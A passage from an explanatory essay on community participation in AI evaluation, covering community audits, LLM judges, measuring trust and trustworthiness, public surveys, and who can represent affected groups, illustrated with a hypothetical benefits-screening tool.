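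For the search "famous doctor", MonoT5 scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, compared with 0.09 for the keyword program. Participants agreed that its results were much better, but noticed that nearly all the doctors were men and most were European, which the relevance score did not reflect.

Experts might also have found the skew. The workshop leaders knew what to look for, since they had already shown participants a search for "chemist" whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity. The Wikipedia articles came from a research competition on fair ranking, in which specialists measure how much exposure different groups receive. Te Hiku Media's speech model is a clearer case of a community finding a problem that a standard measure did not show, because its language specialists found the misspelled words even though the error rate had improved.

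To plant a fault, the researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography. The biography rose from 17th place into the top five for the search "Tylenol". Participants saw only those five results and knew they were taking part in an audit, yet they largely accepted the ranking until the workshop leaders prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think MonoT5's good performance earlier in the session had made participants less critical, which is a form of overtrust. A simple program that looked for suspicious repeated words might have done better, which is a good reason to use community auditors alongside technical tests.

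Community audits can also examine decisions that developers make before they have a system to test. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer participants at a 2025 AI conference split into four groups, and each group spent half an hour on one kind of system. The group considering ad-funded chatbots worried that a user who mentioned their sexuality might see adverts for conversion therapy. The group considering content moderation asked who had defined "sexually explicit", because moderation systems can remove harmless images of drag performers and transgender people. All four groups traced harms back to how developers define the problem and collect data.

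Participants considered benefits as well as dangers. Those discussing therapy chatbots for queer teenagers accepted that a flawed chatbot might still be worth having for someone who cannot safely see a supportive therapist. An evaluation that counts only harms would leave out this benefit.

Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no conventional audit for comparison, so they cannot show that participants found anything a technical team would have missed. The groups discussed types of system rather than working products, and shared worksheets may have steered them towards similar conclusions. The findings are best treated as questions for later tests. An auditor could, for example, create accounts that mention a user's sexuality and record which adverts appear.

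### Participation in a use, a domain or a general model

Most of these projects tested or discussed general-purpose models that their participants had no part in building. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, distinguish three levels at which people might take part, which they name after the layers of a floor:

- The *surface* is a particular use, such as one clinic's tool for writing notes on patients' visits.
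- The *subfloor* is a domain, such as healthcare, in which organisations can share data, tests and rules.
- The *foundation* is the general model underneath, which its developer intends for almost any purpose.

The clinic's tool transcribes what doctors and patients say, so it has to understand many accents without introducing medical errors. A single clinic would not have enough recordings to test this properly. Patient organisations working at the domain level could pool recordings from several communities, use them to improve a shared speech model, and agree on which risks to check. They might ask Black midwives, for example, which errors would be most dangerous in maternity care. Each clinic's patients and staff could then rely on that work when deciding whether they want the tool at all.

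People have the least influence over the general model, partly because nobody can list everyone it will affect or everything it will do, so developers end up asking about abstract values. In an example from Suresh and colleagues, a developer asks a teacher whether a model should put being respectful above stating its intentions clearly. The teacher's experience would be far more useful in deciding whether a particular tutoring program belongs in their classroom.

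The other part is control. A few companies own most of the leading models, and they have little reason to share decisions because they answer to their shareholders and may bear no legal liability for how other people use their products. Suresh and colleagues reviewed the usual ways of taking outside input, including paid ratings of answers, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and public input on a model's rules. They found that in most cases people could advise but the developer decided what to do with the advice, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling".

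Samiksha fits the domain level, and MonitrLLM collects evidence about particular uses. Johnson and colleagues place their work at the surface because each rubric concerns a specific object and community, although the scores describe general image generators. All three could help someone choose between models or reject one. An Indian health organisation could use Samiksha's results to reject Llama, but it could not make any of the three developers improve their model's Malayalam.

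Suresh and colleagues hope that organisations at the domain level can bargain together with developers, as a journalists' union might over the use of its members' articles. Joint pressure should work better than individual complaints, but their examples are hypothetical. Testing at the domain level is also more practical, because many clinics or benefits agencies can share the cost of one good set of test cases.

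### Cost and disagreement

Samiksha paid data workers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation task. Three models produce three pairs of answers per question, so 810 questions require 2,430 comparisons. If one person judges each pair, and each judgment is one task, the comparisons cost 48,600 rupees, or less than $600. But the number of pairs for *n* models is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten models would need 36,450 comparisons. Those would cost 729,000 rupees, or more if several people judged each pair.

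Those figures leave out most of the skilled work. Karya's coordinators trained the writers, tutored some individually and checked their work. The five health organisations volunteered their time, and could spare a few hours for interviews but not the time to write or rate answers. The image study needed 27 participants to produce rubrics for six objects, while the developer of a general image generator would have to consider thousands of communities.

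Johnson and colleagues suggest saving effort by having an AI model draft a rubric and asking the community to check it. If the draft is badly wrong, the developer can hold full workshops. This would probably have worked for the saree. But people may correct what is in the draft and overlook what it leaves out, much as Samiksha's writers followed the examples they had seen.

More participants would not necessarily produce agreement. In the image workshops, participants disagreed about a third of the images, and about 63% of those showing the board game. The researchers left out any criterion that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape. That omission does little harm, because canes with and without tape can both pass. Leaving out disputed criteria would do more harm in a test of the benefits tool. If claimants with fluctuating illnesses wanted a criterion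 about good and bad days, and the others thought it unnecessary, the test would not check for the fault those claimants had noticed.

Samiksha's health organisations reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer and more reassuring ones. A single average score could favour a chatbot that suits neither group. Publishing separate results for each group would avoid this and let a clinic choose one chatbot for its nurses and another for its patients.

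Even agreed criteria can be hard to apply. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, agreed with the first on only 64% of the images of guide canes, but on at least 88% of the images of every other object. Some of the wording was ambiguous. For example, the rule against "heavy embellishments" on a saree was clear to the person who had heard participants accept a decorated border, but not to someone reading it for the first time.

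### Automated scoring and replaced models

Automated judges would make these tests much cheaper. When GPT-4o applied the community rubrics, its verdicts matched the researchers' on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so a program that rejected every image would have matched the researchers at least as often as GPT-4o did on five of the six objects.

GPT-4o could nearly always tell whether a cane was white, but it was poor at judging shapes and arrangements. It accepted the braille in 66% of the notetaker images, whereas the researcher accepted it in 10%. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to participants. Using it alone would therefore have removed much of what the community had contributed.

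Samiksha's automated judges had a similar problem. They rated nearly every answer highly, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two judge models agreed better with each other, at about 0.40. Hamna and colleagues conclude that the models overlooked missing information and subtle errors that people noticed. That is plausible, but inconsistent human ratings would also lower the correlation, and the analysis did not check how consistent those ratings were from one person to another.

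They propose that models do most of the ranking while people check the most important or risky decisions. This could work for eliminating weak models, since all the judges ranked Llama last. It is less safe for choosing between strong ones, because GPT-4o and the human raters ranked the other two differently. Newer models may be better judges than GPT-4o, but evaluators would have to check each one against people's scores before relying on it.

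Scores also go out of date when the tested model is replaced, though the questions and criteria last longer. The image workshops used pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3, yet the rubrics also worked on GPT Image-1 and Flux, which participants had never seen. Some criteria reflect the older generators' mistakes, such as the ban on guide canes with candy-cane stripes. A newer generator could make mistakes the criteria don't cover, so the community would need to review new images from time to time.

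MonitrLLM's results become outdated faster, because each report describes whatever version of ChatGPT the student used that day. A community could track changes by continuing to collect reports, but a two-week pilot is too short for that. Claimants who had helped test a benefits tool would face the same problem whenever the supplier updated it. They could reuse their test cases, but only if the agency told them about the update, gave them access to the new version and paid for another round of scoring.

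## Whether trust and trustworthiness can be measured

Tests designed with communities measure what a system does, but companies and governments also want to know whether people trust it. They may call a survey result, a usage figure or an accuracy score a measure of "trust", although each measures something different.

### Four measures under one name

Suppose the benefits agency wants to report on trust in its invented tool. It could collect four kinds of evidence:

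| Measure | What the agency would record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | How officials or applicants rate the tool in a questionnaire | Whether the tool deserves the rating |
| Behaviour | How often officials follow its flags | Whether they follow from trust, habit or pressure |
| Technical properties | How often its flags are correct | Harms that nobody thought to test for |
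| Fit between trust and performance | Whether officials follow correct flags and overrule wrong ones | Effects on people who cannot overrule it |

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches a system's performance. Calibration is the hardest of the four to measure, because comparing how often people follow the system with how often it is correct is not enough. The tool flagged 320 applicants in Group A, and half of those flags were correct. Suppose two officials each review all 320 and overrule 160. One overrules the 160 wrong flags, while the other overrules 80 wrong flags and 80 correct ones, which is no better than chance. Both look perfectly calibrated on totals, because they follow half the flags and half are correct. To tell the officials apart, the agency has to check individual cases, and for that it needs to know who was really eligible.

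*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an MIT study, reports that participants thought AI answers to medical questions were as valid as doctors' answers, even when the AI's accuracy was low. Models have improved greatly since then, so the same level of trust might match their accuracy better today. Each of the three experiments had about 100 participants, fewer than ten of them Black, which is too few to show whether the match between trust and accuracy differed by race.

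Benefits applicants can't follow or overrule a flag, and they apply whether or not they trust the tool, so their behaviour shows little about their trust. The agency could still compare how much each group of applicants trusts the tool with how often it wrongly flags them. The tool wrongly flags 20% of eligible applicants in Group A and 8.9% in Group B. If both groups have the same amount to lose and trust the tool equally, at least one group trusts it too much or too little.

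### How researchers check a measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. The US health software lacked construct validity because it used the cost of care to measure need, no matter how well it predicted costs. A measure of trust is harder to check because nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers look at how the measure relates to other things.

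Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, did this for a questionnaire about a single piece of health advice. A language model wrote 60 candidate statements, software cut them to 28, and ratings from ten experts cut them to ten. Five measure trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five measure distrust. The researchers then gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. Participants saw the AI's advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. The researchers made three main checks:

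- *Convergent validity*: a measure should agree with measures of related things. The trust score had a correlation of 0.67 with the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems.
- *Divergent validity*: it should not track unrelated things. Its correlations with reading flow, confidence in one's own abilities and mental effort were all below 0.2.
- *Criterion validity*: it should predict the relevant behaviour. Among the 146 people who had initially disagreed with the AI, the trust score had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to its advice.

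The last result, a correlation of 0.35, passed the study's threshold of 0.30 but accounts for only about 12% of the variation in who switched. The correlation for the older questionnaire was 0.24. Kopka and colleagues think theirs did better because most existing scales have people rate a system's qualities instead of their own attitude. That is plausible, although the uncertainty ranges for the two correlations overlap considerably. An organisation that measures reported trust with either questionnaire learns little about whether a particular person will follow the advice.

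Switching to bad advice counted as evidence of the scale's validity just as much as switching to good advice did. That is reasonable for a measure of trust, since people can trust a bad adviser. But it means that even a well-validated trust score is not evidence that a system deserves trust.

### What 43 research papers measured

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, the 2025 review by Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues, found few such checks at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The reviewers searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness" and found 241 items. They removed six short abstracts, then literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling trustworthiness. This left 43 papers.

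The papers' definitions of trustworthiness fell into seven themes. Some papers based it on transparency, audits, ethical qualities such as fairness, effects on society, technical reliability, or how human a system seems, while others borrowed an existing definition such as NIST's. These themes can conflict, since an opaque system with an excellent record is trustworthy if the standard is reliability but not if it is transparency. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, while safety and reliability appeared in three each.

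The measures varied just as much. They included rating scales, how often people agreed with an AI's answer, accuracy statistics, interviews and ethics charters. The review criticizes researchers for confusing measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. It also found that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit verification or validation, meaning evidence from testing or real use that a system had the qualities in question. About a third of the papers argued about what trustworthiness ought to be, so they may have had nothing to validate. But even if all of those are among the 34, about 20 of the remaining 29 papers lacked such evidence.

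Twenty papers examined users' trust in a system, and 12 examined citizens' trust. The rest looked at developers, designers, practitioners and public administrators. Decision subjects had no category of their own, though some of the citizens may have been decision subjects. The review also found little attention to who sets the criteria, whose harms count, or how trust changes after a system fails.

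These gaps may be smaller in the field as a whole. The keyword search would miss a paper on harm to benefit claimants that never used the word "trustworthiness", and by the review's own account, Western institutions have been more strongly represented at both conferences.

### What public surveys ask

Surveys of the public mostly measure reported trust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, conducted online with 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person read about one randomly chosen use of AI (generative AI, healthcare, human resources, or AI in general), then answered the question "How willing are you to trust AI" for that use, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

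The same survey could support several headlines:

- 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust AI.
- 58% saw AI systems as trustworthy.
- 66% used AI regularly.
- 72% accepted its use at least moderately.

Many people evidently use AI without being willing to trust it. The 58% figure is an average of two different judgments: 65% had faith in AI's technical ability, but only 52% had faith in its safety and ethics.

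Willingness to trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), and ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. It was 52% for healthcare and 42% for human resources, where AI informs decisions about hiring and promotion. Younger people, university graduates and people with higher incomes reported more trust. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, although AI systems became much more capable in those two years. People may have been reacting to how organisations used AI, or may have learned more about its limits.

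Gillespie and colleagues note that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries, and that respondents in three countries were more urban than the national population. KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, helped fund the survey, but the university researchers conducted it independently.

Wording affects the results too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The percentages varied with the question, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the overall balance of opinion is more reliable than any single percentage.

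People's answers can still vary with the use of AI they are asked about. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides on insurance claims, the use that would make them decision subjects.

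### What an average hides

A national survey mostly reaches people whom no benefits tool has ever scored. Suppose 100 people rate the tool out of 10. Ninety of them have never applied for a benefit and give it 8, while the ten decision subjects give it 2. The mean is:

(90 × 8 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 7.4

The agency could truthfully announce a mean score of 7.4 even though the ten people most exposed to the tool rated it 2. The mean can also rise while their rating falls. If an advertising campaign raises the other 90 people's rating from 8 to 8.5, and a bad year for applicants lowers the ten's rating from 2 to 1, the mean rises to 7.75.

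Giving each group equal weight produces a score of 5, which describes neither group. Publishing both ratings is better, but ten people are too few to represent all applicants. If a survey asks ten randomly chosen applicants a yes-or-no question and they split evenly, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. Cutting it to 5 points takes nearly 400 applicants. A general poll would include very few applicants, so the agency would have to survey them separately.

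A rating of 2 is a reason to investigate the tool, though it does not prove that the tool is bad. The agency would miss this rating if it looked only at the average.

### Mistrust of doctors and trust in AI

Averages had a similar effect on research comparing trust in AI with trust in people. Several experiments before 2021 found that people preferred human decisions to algorithmic ones, but with little attention to how much participants trusted the humans. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, therefore recruited 187 Black and White Americans and first measured their medical mistrust on a 12-item scale, which included whether doctors had the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind. A week later, participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to either an AI system or a doctor for a cancer check, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

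| | Trust in the AI | Trust in the doctor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower medical mistrust | 4.98 | 5.78 | 0.80 |
| Higher medical mistrust | 4.66 | 5.01 | 0.35 |

The gap was statistically significant only among people with lower mistrust. Lee and Rich concluded that the others found AI and doctors equally trustworthy, but their data don't establish this. They tested each group separately, and a gap that fails a significance test may still be real. The two groups' gaps differ by 0.45 points, and the study's standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.36 for that difference. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

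The gap was smaller mainly because people with higher mistrust trusted the doctor less. They did not rate the AI higher than other participants did, so a hospital could not expect to gain their trust by replacing doctors with software.

Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people. Six of them, all Black, said without prompting that they worried the AI might be biased. Three other Black interviewees thought that AI could not be biased, so even in this small group, race was a poor substitute for asking people what they thought.

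Later studies have tested related questions without repeating the experiment. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On average, people found the human nurse most credible. People more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18, and there was no such link for ChatGPT. The analysis was exploratory. The scepticism scale also measured confidence in managing one's own health, which is different from believing that doctors mistreat one's ethnic group.

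Findings about demographic groups are less consistent. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Black participants reported more trust in AI than White participants, and older people more than younger ones, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among younger people. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, a 2025 experiment, found that mentioning a doctor's use of AI lowered trust in the doctor, whatever the respondent's age, gender, education or political party. An agency has to ask its applicants about the particular system and the institution behind it, because it can't predict their trust from their demographic group.

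### Objections to scoring trust

Pink, Quilty and colleagues object in *Trust, Artificial Intelligence and Software Practitioners* that industry treats trust as a commodity that companies can win. On that view, companies should try to raise a low trust score even when the distrust is justified. Developers can also learn from distrust what to change. *Where is this coming from?* (2026) examined what people wanted from AI that gives information around childbirth. Participants described worse treatment of Black and Brown patients and feared that a system would share their data with child protective services. The researchers turned these concerns into design requirements, including stronger privacy. A developer would have learned from a score that people were wary, but not that they feared a child welfare investigation.

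A company could also raise its trust score by describing its system more persuasively, without improving it. Lee and Rich showed their interviewees four descriptions of the same skin cancer AI. Interviewees generally found it more trustworthy when the description included the amount of training data and a comparison with dermatologists. Fifteen of the 21 preferred a version that also promised to eliminate discrimination. But one interviewee became more worried when a description mentioned fairness, because she had not considered the issue before, so a company seeking a high score would have a reason not to mention it.

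Duenser and Douglas warn that explanations meant to build trust can steer people towards the belief a developer prefers. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* points out that the commercial incentive makes this more likely, because a company loses sales if it tells overconfident customers to trust its product less.

Pink and colleagues also describe trust as a feeling about what will happen next, which changes with a person's circumstances, rather than as a fixed quantity. They cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that polls do not show how people judge whether to trust a particular party with a particular matter. An applicant might trust the agency in January, after a prompt payment, and distrust it in June, after a mistaken demand for repayment. A yearly survey could miss the change or the reason for it.

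This is a good objection to relying on one survey, but a weaker one to measuring trust repeatedly and asking people for their reasons. A sharp fall in trust after the agency changed its letters would be useful to know about. Pink and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness itself depends on circumstances and cannot be a fixed quality of a system or an organisation. Circumstances affect how well a tool works, but its rate of wrongful flags in Group A is the same however anyone feels about it.

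### Which measures survive the objections

Defenders of measurement can reply that without it, neither experts nor communities could show that a system had failed them. An agency can dismiss ten complaints as bad luck more easily than it can dismiss figures showing that it wrongly flags one group at more than twice the rate of another. In Amsterdam, neither the experts who approved Smart Check nor the recipients' representatives who opposed it had evidence of how it would perform on new applications until the city tested it. This is a convincing case for measuring errors and harms, but a much weaker one for measuring trust in order to raise it.

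The measures least vulnerable to the objections are error rates for each group and records of the harm errors caused, such as weeks without payment. An agency can't improve these figures through publicity. It could still define errors in a way that makes the figures look better, so affected people need to help decide what counts as an error.

Measures of how well people's trust matches a system's trustworthiness are useful for officials, doctors and others who can reject the system's advice, provided that evaluators check individual cases and report results for each group separately. People's behaviour is informative about their trust when they have a real alternative. If applicants could ask for a human caseworker without delay or penalty, the share who did so would be better evidence of their trust than the number who apply now.

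Reported trust is most useful as a warning, and raising it should not be a goal in itself. The agency would need to ask decision subjects about distrust as well as trust, and record their reasons. Kopka and colleagues found that trust and distrust were closely related but not exact opposites, so an explanation might calm people's fears without giving them confidence. If applicants' trust is low and their error rate is high, the agency has strong reason to change the tool. If trust is low but the measured error rate is also low, the tests may have missed a harm, or applicants may distrust the tool because they distrust the agency.

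A single score for trustworthiness is the weakest measure. Suppose one tool scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for explainability, and another scores 70 and 80. With equal weights the second tool scores higher overall, 75 to 70, but if accuracy counts double, the first scores higher, about 77 to 73. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* notes that there is no "ground truth" for converting such qualities into a common value. The weights depend on what someone thinks matters most, and applicants, officials and taxpayers could reasonably choose different ones.

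## Who can speak for a community

An agency that wants affected people to help judge the hypothetical benefits tool has to decide whom to invite. Applicants have an obvious claim to be included, and perhaps their carers, the officials who act on its flags, taxpayers, and people who may apply next year do too. They may disagree when they meet, and someone will still have to report what "the community" wants.

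### Deciding who is affected

A vote among affected people can't settle who counts as affected, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains that holding an earlier vote on who may vote raises the same question again, without end.

The best-known answer is the *all-affected principle*, which gives everyone affected by a decision a say in making it. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) connects it with the Roman law maxim that all must approve what touches all. The principle is appealing because people without a say have no control over decisions that shape their lives.

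In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that the principle has no obvious stopping point. Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, sets out the argument, which would apply to the benefits tool like this:

1. Suppose that only people whose lives the decision actually changes should take part. If the agency adopts the tool, applicants should have had a say. If it rejects the tool, nothing changes for them, so they should not. Nobody can tell who should decide until someone has decided.
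2. The principle must therefore include everyone whom any option on the table would affect.
3. But somebody chose those options. If the agency considers only tools for detecting ineligible claims, it leaves out people who are entitled to benefits and have never applied. A tool for finding them could have changed their lives.
4. The principle must therefore include anyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might affect.

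Lagerspetz notes that a dollar spent on software could have gone to almost anything else, so almost anyone might be affected. Goodin accepts the conclusion that, in principle, virtually everyone in the world should vote on virtually everything. Goodin allows only one restriction, counting only probable effects, and that still leaves a very large electorate.

Lagerspetz objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. Including too many people also does harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and a million others vote on it too. The others could change the result, although Goodin thinks they would cancel one another out because people with nothing at stake vote at random. If a million people tossed coins, the gap between the two sides would exceed 1,000 votes nearly a third of the time, and half of those times it would defeat the affected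 people even if they were unanimous. Lagerspetz also points out that people don't vote at random, because they have prejudices and mistaken ideas of their own interests. If only 50.1% of the million disliked benefit claimants, they would produce a majority of 2,000 against them.

Giving people unequal votes on a decision might help. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. An applicant could use most of it on the benefits tool, and a commuter on the buses. The second rule has the advantage that no official has to measure how much each person stands to lose.

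Koenig-Archibugi replies, more practically, that earlier decisions limit later ones. If a legislature has already fixed the budget and the eligibility rules, and the agency may only choose between two tools, the choice mainly affects applicants and staff, and the agency could list them. But the earlier decisions need their own wider group of participants. Otherwise applicants get a say only after other people have settled the questions that matter most to them, such as whether to screen claims by algorithm at all.

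Some philosophers, including Nancy Fraser, prefer the *all-subjected principle*, which counts only people who are subject to an authority's rules. Fraser worries that everything affects everyone to some degree. The principle suits a benefits agency fairly well, since applicants must obey its rules and people abroad need not, but it suits a chatbot company less well, because the company can change people's lives without having legal authority over them. The principle also includes more people than it seems to. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for planning terrorism or counterfeiting the state's currency, so those foreigners would gain a vote on the relevant laws.

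In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that any single principle can settle who gets a say in a decision. Rejected suitors care a great deal whom someone marries, but they don't get a vote, and neither do candidates for a university job. A university might leave the appointment to the whole department or to a committee with outside experts, depending on which serves teaching and research better. Valentini thinks being affected by a decision often bears more on *how* it should be made than on *who* should make it, because decision-makers ought to consider the interests of those affected.

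That argument is persuasive about marriages and jobs, but an agency could misuse it by "considering" applicants' interests without meeting any applicants, and so get those interests wrong. Valentini's more useful point is that the boundary can vary with the task. A carer who has never claimed a benefit belongs in a discussion of which harms to test for, whether or not carers should vote on using the tool. Even without a perfect theory, the agency can publish a list of the groups it has invited, give its reasons, and let anyone it left out object before the work starts.

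### Four tests of a representative

Most agencies can involve only a few of the people on such a list, and those few will speak for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* entry takes Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* as its starting point. Pitkin's work and later writing suggest four questions to ask of anyone who speaks for others:

- Authorisation: did those people, or a procedure they accept, give the representative the role?
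- Accountability: can they demand an explanation, or remove the representative?
- Likeness: does the representative share their experiences or interests?
- Acceptance: do they recognise the representative's claim to speak for them?

Pitkin distrusted likeness, because people can hold representatives to account for their actions but not for their characteristics. Jane Mansbridge thinks likeness helps most when a group distrusts outsiders, or when its members haven't yet worked out what they want. Both could easily be true of benefit claimants who face a new kind of software.

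Mansbridge also distinguishes between accountability as the power to punish a representative, for instance at an election, and accountability as the right to an explanation. If people can choose someone who already wants what they want, they can rely more on explanations and less on monitoring. Claimants who choose their own delegate to an agency's panel might therefore manage with explanations, but they have more need for the power to remove a delegate the agency chose.

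The test of acceptance comes from Michael Saward, who describes representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience. The claim partly creates the group it describes. A campaigner who speaks for "people failed by the benefits system" invites claimants to see themselves that way, and they may or may not agree. But the audience is often not the group being represented. Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating their words as the group's, even if that person doesn't know about the role or want it. An agency does this when it asks one blind employee for an opinion and then records that "blind users approve". The agency can't accept the representative on the group's behalf, because the acceptance that matters is that of the people being represented.

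Here is how four possible representatives of disability claimants would probably do:

| | Authorisation | Accountability | Likeness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity | From its members, if claimants can join | Often to donors and trustees | Depends on its staff and board | Varies; some claimants may not know it exists |
| An elected council | From voters, few of them claimants | Voters can remove it | Usually weak | Wide for its right to govern, less for speaking for claimants |
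| A randomly chosen panel | From a lottery | It can explain itself, but nobody can vote it out | Good if it is large and most people accept the invitation | Depends on whether claimants trust the lottery |
| Paid raters | From the company that hires them | To that company | Depends on recruitment | Claimants seldom know about them |

None of the four passes every test. A council has the clearest public authority, but claimants are a small part of its electorate. A charity may know claimants far better but avoid criticising an agency that funds it.

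Whether random selection is fair depends on the pool. British Columbia used a citizens' assembly of unelected, non-professional members to design a new voting system, a subject on which every resident had a similar claim to be heard. A benefits tool affects some residents more than others. If one resident in 20 claims disability benefit, a randomly selected panel of 20 residents has a 36% chance of including no claimants. The organisers could reserve places for claimants or draw the whole panel from them.

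Paid raters are the weakest representatives, even if they are all claimants. They can supply good evidence about particular answers, as the Samiksha raters in India did. But the company decides what to ask them and what to do with their replies, so it has no grounds for saying that claimants have approved its product.

### Who gets recruited

In practice, developers and researchers usually decide who takes part. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects had recruited participants. They collected the projects from earlier reviews, recent conferences and searches, then classified whom each one recruited, how, and who made the first approach. One project could fall into several categories:

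| Group recruited | Projects |
|---|---|
| People who use the system's output to make decisions | 24 |
| People who create or label data | 23 |
| Decision subjects | 14 |

Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants in five. In the rest, the line between researchers and participants was blurred or the record was unclear. The most common route was through organisations such as charities and universities, which 22 projects used. Twenty projects did not document how they had recruited some of their groups.

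The low figure for decision subjects is limited evidence that AI projects neglect them. Kim and colleagues chose the 37 projects for variety, so the counts don't estimate what is normal in the field. The projects also include a collection of wildlife photographs from the Serengeti and a bird-watching database, neither of which makes decisions about people. But some of the omissions were deliberate. One team built a tool for healthcare workers and did not recruit patients, partly because they were difficult to involve and partly because the team considered their connection with the tool less direct, which patients might dispute.

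Kim and colleagues also contacted ten researchers they knew of and interviewed five. All five relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that a colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any successful collaboration. Another regretted leaving out a group, even though including it could have added years to the study because of obstacles such as ethics approval. This researcher thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. These accounts explain how well-meaning researchers end up with a narrow group. However, Kim and colleagues interviewed no community groups, and they acknowledge that those groups' views are essential to a fuller picture.

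Even a complete list of a system's users and decision subjects would omit people who helped to make it. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. They interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They recruited participants by advertising in researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, and chose people to fill each category.

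A volunteer moderator, whom the study calls Sabrina, knew that companies were using her online community's posts to train language models. She could accept this or leave the community, and she did not regard staying as consent. Fiona, a paid moderator, agreed to a job that her employer described as slightly challenging, but she then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She did not realise that her work was training an AI system. She might also be an unwitting representative by Salkin's definition, if developers treated her judgments as a guide to what a whole population finds unacceptable.

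The interviews show that these problems occur, but a sample of 12 people is too small to show how common they are. Ajmani and colleagues note that none of the participants identified as genderqueer or gender non-conforming. The recruitment method probably also left out a larger group, people who don't know they have contributed to AI. They wouldn't respond to a call for contributors, and they have the least chance to consent.

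### Elite capture and the single view

Recruiting through organisations helps researchers reach people who have no reason to trust a university. It also brings in whoever does best inside those organisations, which is the elite capture that Táíwò warns of. The term comes from research on development aid, where well-connected local people often gain control of money meant for everyone. Such people may sincerely describe the group's needs as they see them from their own position.

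A few mild filters can make the people consulted unrepresentative of their community. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants have a university degree. A tenth of the graduates and a twentieth of the others join a claimants' charity, so it has 20 graduates and 40 non-graduates. Half of these graduates can attend a weekday workshop, but only a quarter of the non-graduates can, which leaves ten of each. Graduates make up a fifth of the applicants, a third of the charity and half of the people available for the workshop, even though nobody has excluded anyone.

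One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees recommended approaching a nonprofit's director of advocacy or programming, because an organisation with such a post probably has time to collaborate. The advice is sensible for a researcher with a deadline, but it further narrows who is consulted, since the smallest groups have no such director.

Electing the delegates would give them authority, but confident people with free time are also more likely to stand for election. The agency could compare participants with all applicants on the characteristics that matter, such as type of illness, income and whether the agency has ever refused them. It could then pay people for their time, hold meetings in the evening, and seek out people from the missing groups.

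A representative panel can still mislead if the agency expects it to produce a single view. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gives the example of a Latino representative who may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Choosing a gay representative would not solve the problem, because no one shares every experience of the people they speak for. Tilton and Toole add that even a Black women's standpoint could hide differences of class, sexuality or disability, which is one reason they favour inclusion over deference.

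Young concludes that there is always a gap between what representatives say and what the people they represent want. In an honest report, the agency would describe that gap rather than write that "claimants support the tool". It could say that most claimants with stable conditions supported the tool, most with fluctuating conditions opposed it, and nobody had asked those without internet access.

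### The cost of being asked

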